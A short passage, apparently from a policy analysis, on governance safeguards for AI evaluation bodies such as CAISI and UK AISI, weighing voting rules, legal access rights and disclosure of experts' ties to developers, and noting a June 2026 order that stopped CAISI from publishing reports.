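Voting rules, such as ANSI's balance rule and FINRA's requirement of a public majority, would matter most at the industry's proposed Standards Authority. CAISI and UK AISI would benefit more from a legal right of access than from voting rules.

Some safeguards also make others harder to apply. A ban on recent ties to developers would shrink the pool of panel members and auditors, while disclosure would shrink it much less. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an expert who discloses ties to one developer should be allowed to advise on tests in general, but not to vote on that developer's models.

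All of these rules are aimed at companies, so none would have kept CAISI's reports public in June 2026, when the White House ordered CAISI to stop publishing them.
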